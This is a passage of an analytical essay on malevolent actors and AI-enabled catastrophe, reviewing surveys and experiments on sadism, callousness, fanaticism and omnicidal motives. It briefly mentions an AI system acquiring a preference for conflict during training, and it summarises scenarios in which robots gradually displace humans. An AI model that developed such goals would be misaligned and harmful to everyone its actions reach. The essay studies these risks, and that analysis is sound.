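- **Negative utilitarians** believe that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering. As the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958, this seems to imply that it would be right to destroy humanity, since nobody would be left to suffer.
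- **Idiosyncratic actors** have personal reasons, such as a grudge against society. Torres gives the example of school shooters who want to kill as many people as possible before they die.

Torres's *Agential Risks* (2016) asks who would press a button that caused human extinction. Anyone who pressed it would have to be willing to die and want everyone else dead. That rules out most terrorists and nearly all governments. A group fighting for national independence, for example, needs its nation to survive. Torres found no notable group that wanted to kill everyone, including its own members, but thought the type with idiosyncratic motives might have the most potential members.

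Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, similarly distinguish individuals from groups. With eight billion people in the world, they think it almost certain that at least a handful want to exterminate humanity. But this would be much harder for one person than for a group, and a group has to agree on it. People join ordinary terrorist groups because of family ties, romance or a desire for excitement, and few would help kill everyone for those reasons. The group would need a shared ideology that called for extermination, and few ideologies do. They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe in the near to medium term. This is reassuring as long as attackers need a group, but an AI system that could do the work of several experts might remove that need.

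Few of the people on Torres's list are malevolent in the usual sense. A negative utilitarian might press the button out of compassion for everyone alive. He could give others' welfare a high positive weight *w* and be horrified by sadism, so a personality test designed to find callous or cruel people would probably miss him.

Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, revises the scheme by separating what such people want to do from why. Torres lists four aims: to kill a large part of humanity, to destroy civilisation, to start a global or apocalyptic war, and to cause human extinction. People with similar motives can have different aims. For example, one ecological extremist might want humans to die out, while another would be satisfied if humans went back to living without industry.

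A person's aim is useful to know because it affects his choice of weapon. Torres's earlier article suggests that a negative utilitarian would avoid a weapon that left many injured survivors, because this would increase suffering. He would prefer something that killed either everyone or nobody, such as hypothetical self-replicating nanobots. Someone who wanted only to bring down civilisation would be more likely to choose an engineered disease or nuclear weapons.

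It can be hard to tell who wants the world to end. Meggitt complains that scholars use the phrase "apocalyptic terrorism" inconsistently, and that many apply it to any terrorism that might be catastrophic, whatever the terrorists believe. *Who shapes global risk*, an essay that reviews this debate, adds that terrorist groups sometimes talk more about the end of the world when they need recruits. Counting the groups that use such language would therefore overstate how many want the world to end.

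### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

People who want to cause a catastrophe usually have to complete a series of difficult steps. To use a biological weapon, for example, they have to design it, make it, test it and release it without getting caught. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models this process, assuming there are a few very powerful actors and many weak ones. It finds that if a biological catastrophe happened, a powerful actor would probably be responsible. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become more likely to be responsible.

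A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose one government laboratory and a million amateurs all try to make the same weapon. The laboratory has a 90% chance of completing each step, and each amateur has a 10% chance. The table gives the average number of successes.

| Steps needed | Government laboratory | A million amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.0001 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 1 |
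| 3 | 0.73 | 1,000 |

With ten steps, the laboratory is about 3,500 times as likely to succeed as all the amateurs together, but with six, the amateurs are more likely to succeed. AI could shift the danger towards amateurs in this way by doing some of the steps for them or making each one easier. Someone watching the number of steps fall from ten to seven might see no amateur attacks and conclude that amateurs were harmless, even though removing one more step would make them the main danger.

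*Who shapes global risk* takes the model as evidence that we should worry mainly about powerful institutions for now. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about future biological weapons. It attributes most of the risk to poorly resourced people with bad intentions, because many would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available, and AI might make it so. It acknowledges that bioterrorism has so far been very rare and done little damage, but argues that this is mostly because of the limits of technology. The two views are compatible if the number of steps is still high but about to fall. But the second relies on a guess about how many people have the motive, and the essay warns readers not to take its estimates too literally.

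### Shrinking the residual

Bostrom thinks that reducing the small number of people who might destroy civilisation would help surprisingly little. He estimates that halving this group, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual", might reduce the risk from technologies like easy-to-make nuclear weapons by only 5% or 10%.

His reason is that we don't know how destructive such a technology would be. If it let an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks it would be roughly as likely to let them kill one million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Killing 15% of humanity, or 1.2 billion people, would take 1,200 attackers at a million deaths each, but only 12 at a hundred million each. If 10,000 people were ready to attack, halving their number would not prevent devastation in any of these cases. If 2,000 were ready, halving their number would prevent it only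 if each attacker killed one million. In the example of a billion AI users, halving the number of would-be killers made a bigger difference, cutting the chance of at least one success from 63% to 39%, because the expected number of successes happened to be close to one.

Bostrom makes an exception for the first few years of a new technology, when perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. Screening those specialists carefully could then reduce the risk considerably and allow more time for other defences.

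Bostrom thinks a world with such technologies would, in the long run, need extremely effective policing. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that sends everything to an AI system, which alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Bostrom acknowledges that mass surveillance could have very serious downsides, but mostly sets them aside to focus on what protection would require.

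Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that we should study the apocalyptic residual and try to reduce it. He argues that experience can turn someone into a member. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity, and when she later receives a message from an alien civilisation, she invites it to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the residual.

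If he is right, surveillance could undermine itself. A system that caught 90% of attackers would not reduce successful attacks if life under it made ten times as many people want to attack. Ćirković recommends resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalising the people they have embittered. He thinks these people may be easier to deradicalise than other extremists, since someone who hated a tyranny probably has some moral sense to appeal to. He argues that reducing the residual could gain time even if it never shrinks to zero.

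Ćirković's evidence is weak, because a novel can show how tyranny might make someone want to end the world, but not how often this happens. Ye Wenjie's main collaborator is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism, which a freer society would not necessarily have prevented. Still, Ćirković's proposal does not depend on knowing the exact size of the effect, and most of what he recommends would be worth doing anyway.

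### Sadism or callous self-interest

People who worry about rulers rather than lone attackers disagree about whether sadism or callous self-interest is worse. Suppose 100 people each have the same realistic chance of controlling the most powerful AI, and twenty of them are callous and one is a sadist. The sadist adds more to the expected suffering than all the callous people together only if his rule would cause more than twenty times as much suffering as the rule of one callous person.

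A callous ruler may have little reason to hurt anyone once he is secure, while a sadist could devote much of the AI's resources to causing suffering. Buhler makes a similar point about malevolence in general, arguing that a merely irresponsible person with advanced AI might cause human extinction, but a malevolent one could bring about something worse.

The case for worrying more about callous people than sadists is that they are more common and possibly better at getting power. A commenter on Althaus and Baumann's essay accepted that sadistic leaders might pose a special s-risk, but doubted that they add much to other existential risks. The commenter pointed out that open sadism often provokes opposition, and asked whether Hitler, Stalin and Mao would have killed fewer people if they had been psychopaths who took no pleasure in cruelty. If not, removing sadists from power while tolerating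 other dark traits would prevent little of the harm.

Althaus agreed that sadism is not clearly worse than the dark triad. He thought Machiavellianism and narcissism were probably more pronounced in Hitler and Stalin than sadism. But he disputed the reader's suggestion that Hitler had been fairly cautious about dangerous weapons, arguing that a less malevolent German leader would probably have been more careful.

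Althaus has also said that he is less interested in people who want to kill everyone than in people who would make the long-term future worse if they had a lot of influence. This is partly because the second group is plausibly much larger. Hitler, Mao and Stalin did not want to destroy the world, but giving any of them advanced AI would still have been a disaster.

This is a good reason to worry about would-be dictators, but it doesn't show that omnicidal people are a minor cause of extinction risk. Dictators need subjects, so even a large number of would-be dictators would have no reason to kill everyone. An omnicidal person would need only one sufficiently deadly weapon to cause extinction, and AI may make such a weapon easier to get.

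Much of the disagreement therefore comes from focusing on different catastrophes. For deliberate extinction, the main concern is the few people who want everyone dead, especially if the means become widely available. For a permanent dictatorship, the main concern is callous and fanatical people who seek power. If extreme suffering matters most, sadism could be a greater concern than either group, despite being rarer, and so could a fanatic's wish to punish. Surveys can be used to estimate how much rarer sadism is and how often it occurs in people who are also callous and ambitious.

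Buhler argues that malevolent people may be overrepresented among those who control AI, because malevolent traits seem to go with seeking power and often with getting it. This is a reason to worry more about both callous and sadistic rulers. It would shift concern towards callous rulers only if callousness helps people gain power and sadism doesn't.

### Malice and carelessness

A catastrophe may not require malice. In an article on who would destroy the world, Torres imagines 500 people with access to a doomsday button, each with a 1% chance of pressing it by accident in any decade. The chance that someone presses it within ten years is over 99%. If instead the only danger came from a murderous motive found in one person in a million, there would be a 99.95% chance that none of the 500 had it. Anyone can make a mistake, so carelessness is much more common than any malevolent trait.

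But accidents are usually less destructive than deliberate attacks. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes only about 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe to well-intentioned accidents. A disease that could kill a substantial fraction of humanity would probably need several harmful features at once, and a well-meaning scientist has no reason to combine them. The essay's one exception is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in ordinary life. Some well-meaning scientists had hoped to create them eventually, and the bacteria might have been catastrophic even if nobody meant harm.

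Malice and carelessness can also combine. According to the same essay, governments are unlikely to release a catastrophic biological weapon on purpose, and over 80% of the risk from state weapons programmes comes from accidental or unauthorised release. In such a case, the weapon would exist because somebody wanted to be able to kill people, but an accident such as a faulty seal might cause the deaths.

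Careless people can also give malicious ones the means they need. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a research team that publishes an AI system with biological abilities in the hope of saving lives, although others could use it to develop weapons. Whichever team worries least about the danger may effectively decide whether such a system is published. If ten teams have similar systems and each has a 10% chance of publishing, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them does. In the formula at the start of this section, the careless team increases access, so the harm it does depends on how many malicious people would use the system.

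*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how everyone might die without anyone intending to kill. In this scenario, robots gradually take over almost all work and gain legal rights. Companies find that covering farmland with solar panels pays better than growing food, and most people starve. This could happen without any sadists or fanatics, through many decisions that each make economic sense to the people making them.

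Malice plays a small part in some of the scenarios that Critch and Tsimerman class as intentional. In one, countries program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically whenever an enemy crosses a line, and a series of small violations grows into a world war. In another, a robotics company at war with governments releases a deadly disease and hopes to bargain with the vaccine. They count these as intentional because someone meant to kill some people, though no one intended to kill nearly everyone. But the motives are mainly fear and self-preservation, which are among the most common motives. Critch and Tsimerman don't estimate how likely each scenario is, so their taxonomy can't show whether malice or its absence is the greater danger.

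*Who shapes global risk* argues that powerful institutions are the main problem. Armies, fossil fuel companies and technology companies have the resources to endanger the world, and competition and profit encourage them to accept the risk. They keep the gains while everyone else shares the danger. Such an institution can behave much like a callously self-interested person even if most of its employees are kind. Torres now thinks researchers should study these institutions, which the scholar Luke Kemp calls "Agents of Doom", as well as people who want to destroy the world.

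Buhler, who thinks malevolence may deserve to be a priority in its own right, lists several reasons why it might not. Ordinary security would stop many malevolent people without anyone having to identify them. For example, a would-be tyrant seems less likely to steal an AI model himself than to buy it from a thief who only wanted money, and good security would stop either of them. Comparably bad outcomes could also happen without malevolent people, since an AI system might develop a preference for conflict during training.

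Buhler also lists other reasons not to prioritize work on malevolence. Most of the expected harm from malevolence probably comes from a few extremely bad and quite improbable scenarios, so people who are reluctant to bet on small chances might prefer to work on something else. Discussing these scenarios could also give someone harmful ideas. Buhler thinks malevolent people are much more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than suffering on an astronomical scale, so anyone who doubts that humanity's long-term survival would be good has less reason to prioritize stopping them. Buhler thinks these objections may be as strong as the arguments for prioritizing this work.

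## Surveys: how common the traits are and whether they come apart

Most of what psychologists know about how common malevolent motives are comes from self-report surveys. People may lie to hide their sadism, or claim to be sadistic for fun. But surveys have included tens of thousands of people who have never been to prison or seen a psychiatrist. They can give a rough idea of how many people want to hurt others, how many merely don't care whether others are hurt, and how much the two groups overlap.

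### The Dark Factor

On a typical questionnaire, people rate their agreement with statements such as "It is hard for me to see someone suffering" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Psychologists reverse the scores for kind statements like this one, so that a higher number always means a more malevolent answer, and then average all the scores. They include kind statements because some people agree with almost anything and would look malevolent if agreeing always raised their scores.

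Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler proposed the Dark Factor, or D, in 2018 to explain why people who score highly on one dark trait tend to score highly on others. They used 93 statements from questionnaires on nine traits, including sadism, spitefulness, psychopathy and moral disengagement (persuading oneself that one's bad behaviour is acceptable). They then fitted a model in which each answer has three parts:

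answer = *a* × D + *b* × specific trait + noise

Here D is the person's level of the common factor, and the specific trait is the part unique to one trait, such as spitefulness. The numbers *a* and *b*, called loadings, measure how strongly the answer reflects each. A computer looks for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between all the answers. For example, if a statement about spite has a D loading of 0.7 and a statement about entitlement has one of 0.6, the model predicts a correlation of 0.42 (0.7 × 0.6) between them, even though they come from different questionnaires.

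The three psychologists define D as a tendency to pursue one's own ends while ignoring, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. Someone might believe that life is a ruthless competition, or that stupid people deserve to be cheated.

*Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019) introduced shorter questionnaires. Only ten of the original 93 statements expressed kindness, and about a quarter barely reflected D. The researchers started again with 184 statements about 12 traits, reworded about a third of them for better balance, and chose the 70, 35 and 16 that worked best. The samples included more than 165,000 people, most of whom had read about D in the news and visited a website to get their own score. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check, gave the same answer throughout or took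 less than two seconds per statement.

D seems fairly stable. In earlier research by the same group, people's ranking on D changed little over four years, and D predicted how their particular dark traits would develop. Hilbig (2022), in *The Dispositional Essence of Proactive Social Preferences*, reports that D predicts many kinds of behaviour in which people gain at others' expense.

### What a common factor does not show

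People who are good at arithmetic tend to have large vocabularies too, which psychologists explain with a general factor of intelligence, but arithmetic and vocabulary are still different skills. Similarly, D shows that dark traits tend to occur in the same people, but Moshagen and colleagues note that those people may have different motives. One person with a high D may hardly notice the harm he does, another may notice and not care, and a third may enjoy it. The first two have a *w* of about zero and the third has a negative *w*, so the third could behave very differently from the others with powerful AI.

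A callous man and a sadist could also get the same score. On a questionnaire that is half about exploiting people and half about hurting them, the callous man might score 5 on every statement about exploitation and 3 on the rest, while the sadist does the reverse, so both would average 4.

In the group's research, once D was known, the specific traits rarely improved predictions of how people would behave. This suggests that such differences might not matter much, but that depends on the behaviour. In one of the 2019 tests, people could cheat to get out of a boring task. A callous person and a sadist both have a reason to do that, so cheating doesn't show which trait someone has. D also predicted behaviour in a task designed to measure sadism, but this correlation does not show that everyone who hurt others in the task had the same reason.

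Psychologists also disagree about whether D is anything new. *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality*, a paper on testing employees, mentions two rival explanations of the common core. One is low Honesty-Humility and the other is low Agreeableness, traits from two different standard models of personality. If either is right, the core of malevolence is largely a lack of ordinary decency, which sounds more like callousness than a wish to hurt people.

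The names of the traits may not separate motives well either. *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes to approximate the common core of aversive personality* argues that dark traits differ from each other mainly in the parts that are not dark. Psychopathy, for instance, combines meanness with poor self-control, and the poor self-control distinguishes it from the other traits. If so, learning that someone is a psychopath rather than a narcissist may tell us more about how impulsive they are than about what they want to do to people.

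Even when two traits are strongly correlated, people who score very high on one often don't score very high on the other. For example, if two traits have a correlation of 0.5 and scores on both follow a bell curve, only about 24% of people in the top 5% on one trait will also be in the top 5% on the other. If the traits were unrelated, the figure would be 5%.

Sadism and spite are correlated, but there is little evidence on how often one occurs without the other. *The psychology of spite and the measurement of spitefulness* (Marcus et al., 2014) introduced a questionnaire on spite and found that spiteful people tend to score higher on the dark triad, which other studies have linked to sadism. Lasko (2021) found a direct correlation between sadism and spite. Some of this overlap may come from the wording of the questions, since someone who agrees that they would pay to hurt an enemy could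 be sadistic, spiteful or both. A survey could better distinguish the two traits by asking whether respondents would still want to thwart an enemy who never found out.

### What people admit to

The largest public set of answers to the D16, the 16-statement questionnaire, covers more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. *What is malevolence?* reports some of the results for individual statements.

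| Statement, in shortened form | Share giving the darker answer |
|---|---|
| I'd like to make some people suffer, even if I went to hell with them | 16.7% agree, including 6.4% strongly |
| I'd take a punch if someone I disliked got two | 21.1% agree, including 7.7% strongly |
| Hurting people would make me very uncomfortable | 11.8% disagree, including 3.6% strongly |
| It is hard for me to see someone suffering | 11.4% disagree, including 3.8% strongly |
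| It's wise to keep information to use against people later | 14.5% strongly agree |
| Most people deserve respect | 3.7% strongly disagree |

Someone who would accept one punch so that another person gets two, as in the punch statement, has a *w* of −½ or lower towards that person. Taken literally, the responses show that a fifth of people have a strongly negative *w* towards someone they dislike, but they don't show that these people would want a stranger to be punched.

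The answers also suggest that wanting to hurt particular people is different from being callous in general. About 21% of respondents would take the punch, but only about 12% deny that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable, so at least about 9% would take the punch without denying the discomfort. Many of these are presumably ordinary people who have an enemy.

The D16's labels for these statements can be misleading. The D16 lists the statement about discomfort under sadism, although a person could disagree with it simply because he feels nothing. It lists the statement about hell under "Frustralia", a kind of amorality that arises from frustration. *What is malevolence?* reasonably treats the first as a sign of callousness and the second as a sign of sadism.

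But even the second statement leaves the motive unclear. A respondent might take "some people" to mean an ex-husband, a rival football team or the man who abused their daughter. Someone who wants revenge, or who believes wrongdoers deserve punishment, could agree with it as readily as a sadist. Open vengefulness is also fairly common. In the 2021 round of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, about 12% of respondents chose one of the top three points on a seven-point scale when asked whether they take revenge for a serious wrong.

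Some of those who agreed with the statement about hell were probably joking or not paying attention. *What is malevolence?* suggests that 4% of answers might be insincere, which would still leave nearly 13%. Others may have been expressing anger, since it is hard to believe that one person in six would really accept damnation to hurt somebody. The percentages are also not weighted to match each country's population.

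Dishonest answers probably mostly make these traits look rarer than they are, because people have more reason to hide cruelty than to invent it. Some people may also fail to see it in themselves. In one study cited by *What is malevolence?*, 266 participants from two German universities each asked three people who knew them to rate their personality. Participants' self-ratings correlated with their acquaintances' ratings at 0.46 for callousness, but only 0.16 for exploitativeness and entitlement.

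More than two million people have filled in the questionnaires on the Dark Factor website. About 3% of them had an average score of 4 or more. Someone who gave the darker answer to every statement, but never chose "strongly", would average 4. *What is malevolence?* describes such answers as concerning in someone with significant influence over transformative AI. The percentage may differ in the general population, because the respondents chose to visit a website that measures dark traits.

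Surveys are much less useful for counting very rare people. Suppose that one person in a million would kill everyone if he could. A sample of 37,000 would have less than a 4% chance of including even one such person. If it did include one and he answered honestly, he would be lost among about 1,500 people who answered insincerely, if the estimate that 4% of respondents do so is right. So the D16 can neither confirm nor refute Bostrom's guess about the size of the apocalyptic residual. It does suggest that milder forms of the wish to hurt someone are more than 100,000 times as common as the one-in-a-million rate supposed here.

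### The need for chaos

Michael Bang Petersen and other political scientists have asked more directly about destruction, using a questionnaire they developed on the "need for chaos", a desire to tear down the existing order. One of its statements is that society should be burned to the ground, and another describes fantasising about a natural disaster wiping out most of humanity so that a small group can start again.

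In *Some people just want to watch the world burn* (2021), Arceneaux, Gravelle, Petersen and colleagues used representative surveys from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. They grouped respondents with similar patterns of answers and found signs of two motives. Some chaos-seekers seemed to want to rebuild society, while others seemed to enjoy destruction for its own sake. The chaos-seekers did not share a political outlook, and many felt that society had pushed them aside.

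The distinction matters because the two groups would want different things from a dangerous technology. Someone who hopes to rebuild society needs survivors and might lose interest if he could get the changes he wants another way, whereas someone who enjoys destruction has no such reason to stop. But agreeing that society should burn is an easy way to complain about politicians, and most people who agree have probably never considered how many would die. These surveys are therefore stronger evidence of widespread resentment than of widespread omnicidal intent.

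### Punishing people forever

The most alarming survey results concern punishment. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in Britain, China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United States that measured how many people would like to see others suffer unbearable pain forever. The researchers studied this because advanced AI might one day make such suffering possible.

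They counted an answer as "consistent and concerning" only if it met three conditions:

1. The person agreed, choosing at least 5 on a seven-point scale, that if hell didn't exist we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever.
2. Asked how long the most evil people should experience unbearable pain, the person chose "Forever", the last of 11 options.
3. Asked what proportion of the world's population deserves unbearable pain forever, the person said at least 1%.

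The third condition excludes people who had only a few tyrants in mind, since 1% of humanity is about 80 million people. In Britain, Pakistan and the United States, 11–14% met all three conditions, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The researchers also tried replacing the first condition with one of two others, either that the person would personally create a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever or that the world should have such a system. The results were similar, at 7–11% in the first three countries and 16–24% in the others.

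Belief in hell doesn't seem to explain the pattern. China, where most people are atheists or agnostics, was in the higher group, and Pakistan, which is mostly Muslim, was in the lower one.

These percentages exclude nearly two-thirds of the people surveyed. The researchers kept only the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said they had answered with complete honesty, gave a plausible age and gave roughly coherent percentages. They would have excluded someone who said that 80% of people deserve extremely happy lives and 60% deserve unbearable pain forever, because the two add up to more than 110%.

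Random clicking can't account for these results, even though so many people were discarded. Someone answering at random would agree with the statement about hell three times in seven, choose "Forever" once in 11, and nearly always put at least 1% of humanity in the third answer, so they would meet all three conditions only about 4% of the time. The researchers also report that the 748 participants who passed stricter rules gave similar, though somewhat less punitive, answers, and that looser rules made little difference.

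Systematic misunderstanding is a more serious problem, especially outside Britain and the United States. Professional translators worked on the questions, but a phrase like "evil people" may still mean different things in different languages. In the Pakistani sample, 51% agreed that we should create hell. Only 25% agreed and also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% also said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. Some of those who agreed at first but didn't give the later answers may have wanted hell as a deterrent that nobody would need to suffer, but others were probably inconsistent. Only 13% of the Pakistani sample had passed the checks, so we can learn very little about Pakistan from its low rate.

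The samples don't represent their countries. In the United States, 39% of participants from one recruitment site were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% from another site, which was much closer to the national figure. People on these sites often complete surveys quickly for money. The researchers suspect that some participants treated the questions as little more than a chance to condemn evil people.

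Someone who answers a survey question just to condemn evil might be horrified by an actual torture chamber. At present, anyone who wanted to build one would have to find the money, recruit helpers and listen to the screams, with many chances to change their mind. The researchers point out that powerful AI could remove most of these obstacles by asking its user what they wanted and then doing it. This would make a thoughtless answer more dangerous, but it does not make the survey a better guide to what people would say if they knew their answer counted.

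The survey also shows which motives go together. Wanting to create hell had a correlation of 0.25 with sadism, measured by a questionnaire that the researchers chose because it doesn't mention people deserving to suffer. Its correlations with statements about fanaticism ranged from 0.26 to 0.37. The highest was with the view that society should always follow the respondent's core principles, whether or not other people agree. The correlation was 0.34 with claiming to do more for one's religion than any other follower, and 0.32 with believing in sources of knowledge that nobody should ever doubt.

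These correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.25 means that differences in sadism account for roughly 6% of the variation in the wish to create hell. Careless answers may have hidden part of the connection, while a tendency to agree with every statement may have exaggerated it. Still, if the desire for eternal punishment were mostly sadism, the correlation should have been much higher. Many people who want others to suffer forever appear to think it is just. This supports treating retributivism and sadism as separate motives.

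### Support for ideological violence

The same essay uses opinion polls to estimate that the world has 500 million to 1 billion ideological fanatics, or about 6–12% of humanity. It treats support for ideological violence as the best available sign of fanaticism, on the grounds that people who endorse such violence are usually both certain of their beliefs and full of hatred for the other side.

Some of the polls fit this purpose fairly well. The essay estimates from a 2008–09 Pew Research Center survey that about 100 million African Christians think violence against civilians in defence of Christianity is sometimes or often justified, and from a 2013 Pew survey that about 150 million Muslims think the same of suicide bombing in defence of Islam. Other polls fit less well. About 20% of American adults agree that God has called Christians to exercise "dominion" over all areas of society, but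 that could mean winning elections. The essay gives little weight to a poll suggesting that 40 million Americans agree that patriots may have to resort to violence to save the country, because many of them may have been thinking of a foreign invasion.

The total therefore depends heavily on the cutoff, as acknowledged in the essay. It probably overstates the number of people who would help to kill anyone, since approving of violence by others is much easier than taking part. But even if only one in a thousand of those counted would take part, that would be 500,000 to a million people, far more than Bostrom's figure of about 8,000. Most of them would want to defeat particular enemies rather than end the world.

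### Managers and politicians

Psychopathy is the trait with the most data, but estimates of how common it is vary greatly with the method. *What is malevolence?* cites a 2021 review by Sanz-García and colleagues, which combined 16 samples from Western countries, covering 11,497 adults. The review classified 4.5% of them as psychopaths, with a margin of error from 1.6% to 7.9%. With the Psychopathy Checklist, the standard tool in prisons, the figure was 1.2%. Critics say the checklist puts too much weight on criminal behaviour, so it may miss callous people who have avoided trouble with the law.

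In samples from certain professions, the rate was 12.9%, nearly three times the overall figure. Some of the people in these samples were managers and executives, but others worked in procurement or advertising, which doesn't usually give a person much power. The result is consistent with callous people being good at getting promoted, but they may also prefer some kinds of work.

Estimates of narcissistic personality disorder vary even more. In a 2010 study, Trull and colleagues used interviews with 43,093 American adults to estimate how common it is. They estimated 6.2% when a diagnosis required five of nine symptoms and at least one had to cause problems in the person's social or working life, but 1.0% when every symptom had to cause distress or problems. The stricter rule makes sense for a doctor deciding whom to treat, but it is a poor choice for judging who might misuse power because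 it leaves out narcissists who are happy and doing well at work.

Direct evidence on politicians is scarce. Maier and colleagues (2022) gave candidates for German state parliaments six statements from the D questionnaires. On the five-point scale, the candidates averaged about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students in another study, which is equivalent to answering one step darker on three or four of the six statements. Younger candidates scored higher than older ones, so the students' youth probably doesn't explain their lower scores. But the candidates may have included a larger share of men, who tend to score higher on dark traits, so a comparison with adults of the same age and sex would be more convincing. Candidates who were further to the right or more ideologically extreme scored higher.

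Politicians probably understate their dark traits more than students do, since they have more to lose, so the true gap could be wider. But the politicians in this sample were candidates for a state parliament, and many presumably lost, so the findings may not apply to national leaders.

Other studies examine why people with dark traits might end up in charge. *Climbing the Dark Ladder* found that all three dark triad traits are associated with a desire for status. It suggests that the outgoing, assertive side of these traits helps people most in winning prestige, while the hostile side may matter more for gaining status by intimidation. A German survey followed 1,526 adults and found that those keenest on being admired were slightly more likely to be supervising others two years later, but those keenest on putting rivals down were not. Psychopathy can also be a handicap, and its impulsive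 side is associated with imprisonment and homelessness.

Much less is known about sadists. A 2019 study by Houston found that all four dark tetrad traits are associated with wanting power, especially narcissism and psychopathy. *What is malevolence?* cites older research linking sadism to a desire for dominance, but says this may only reflect the other dark traits that sadists tend to have. People who want power also don't always get it. Surveys therefore give some reason to expect callous and narcissistic people to be more common in positions of power than in the general population, but little reason to expect that sadism itself helps anyone reach those positions.

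Sadists could still benefit from being callous. Suppose 5% of people are callous, and 5% of callous people are sadists, compared with 1% of everyone else. If callousness helps people become leaders, so that 15% of leaders are callous, the proportion of sadists rises only from 1.2% in the population to 1.6% among leaders. But the proportion who are both callous and sadistic triples, from 0.25% to 0.75%.

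## Experiments: who will pay or work to hurt others

Experimenters can give people the chance to hurt someone, rather than asking whether they would like to, as a survey does. They can also change one detail at a time, such as how much money or effort the harm takes, who will find out, and whether the victim provoked them. A callous person should lose interest when there is nothing to gain, while someone who wants the harm itself should be willing to give up money or effort to cause it.

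### Bugs and noise

In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) asked 71 psychology students to choose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring pain from ice water. Those who chose to kill bugs received a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. They dropped the bugs in and heard a crunch, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

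Nineteen students chose to kill bugs and another 19 chose to help kill them. When the researchers held sex, fear of bugs and the other dark traits constant, a rise of one standard deviation in sadism roughly doubled the odds of choosing to kill. Without the adjustments for sex and fear of bugs, the link was weaker, and one at least that strong would appear by chance about one time in ten if sadism made no difference.

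A callous student might also have chosen the grinder, since he had no reason to endure ice water to spare a pill bug. The students' moods afterwards are better evidence of sadism. Among the more sadistic students, those who killed reported much more pleasure than those who did another job, while the job made no difference to the pleasure reported by the least sadistic. But the students picked their own jobs, so the more sadistic students who turned down the grinder may already have been in a worse mood.

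In *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression*, Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues (2020) made using the grinder optional. According to Young (2022), in *People behave more sadistically when they're bored*, 129 people each watched a 20-minute film in a cubicle with three named maggots, which they could shred. Only 13 people did, of whom 12 were watching a waterfall, which the researchers had chosen to be boring, and one was watching a documentary about the Alps. Killing was much rarer when people could do nothing instead, which suggests that many of the students in the earlier study mainly wanted to avoid cleaning toilets.

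In Buckels and colleagues' second experiment, another 71 students played a reaction-time game against an opponent who did not exist. Before each round, the student chose how loud a blast of noise, from 0 to 10, the opponent would get if he lost. The opponent always chose 0, so the student had nothing to avenge. After each win, 32 of the students could deliver the blast immediately. The other 39 first had to count how often a particular letter appeared in two or three paragraphs of nonsense text. The table gives the correlation of each trait with the strength of the immediate blasts, and with how often students did the counting to deliver a blast.

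| Trait | Free blasts | Blasts that took work |
|---|---|---|
| Sadism | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Psychopathy | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Narcissism | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.12 | 0.04 |

When blasting an opponent with noise took no work, psychopathy predicted who would do it at least as well as sadism did, but it was worse at predicting who would work for the chance. We would expect this if psychopaths mostly don't mind hurting people, while sadists want to. The more sadistic students also tended to turn up the noise once they learned that the opponent would not retaliate.

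But the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Judging by the paper's statistics, the last column covers only about 27 people, too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.40 from one of 0.22. After adjusting for the other dark traits, Buckels and colleagues found a link between sadism and working to harm others, but chance alone would produce a link that strong about one time in twelve. Psychologists usually want that probability to be below one in twenty.

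The questionnaires may also fail to separate sadism from psychopathy. FORRT's *The next distinction without a difference*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2024 study that confirmed Blötner and Mokros's earlier finding that scales for the two traits are largely redundant. A newer experiment, *Examining motivational profiles in the dark personality tetrad*, gives the distinction some support. Participants could earn points by approaching unpleasant images, and the more sadistic ones did so for fewer points, even after the researchers adjusted for psychopathy. But looking at an unpleasant image hurts nobody, so the experiment is closer to a test of what people like to look at than of cruelty.

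### Whether the victim has to suffer

*Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) reports eight studies with 2,255 people in total. Sadistic people were more aggressive than others towards both innocent targets and people who had provoked them, and they enjoyed the aggression more. Their enjoyment depended on believing that the target had suffered, so the excitement of, for example, blasting a stranger with noise does not fully explain it.

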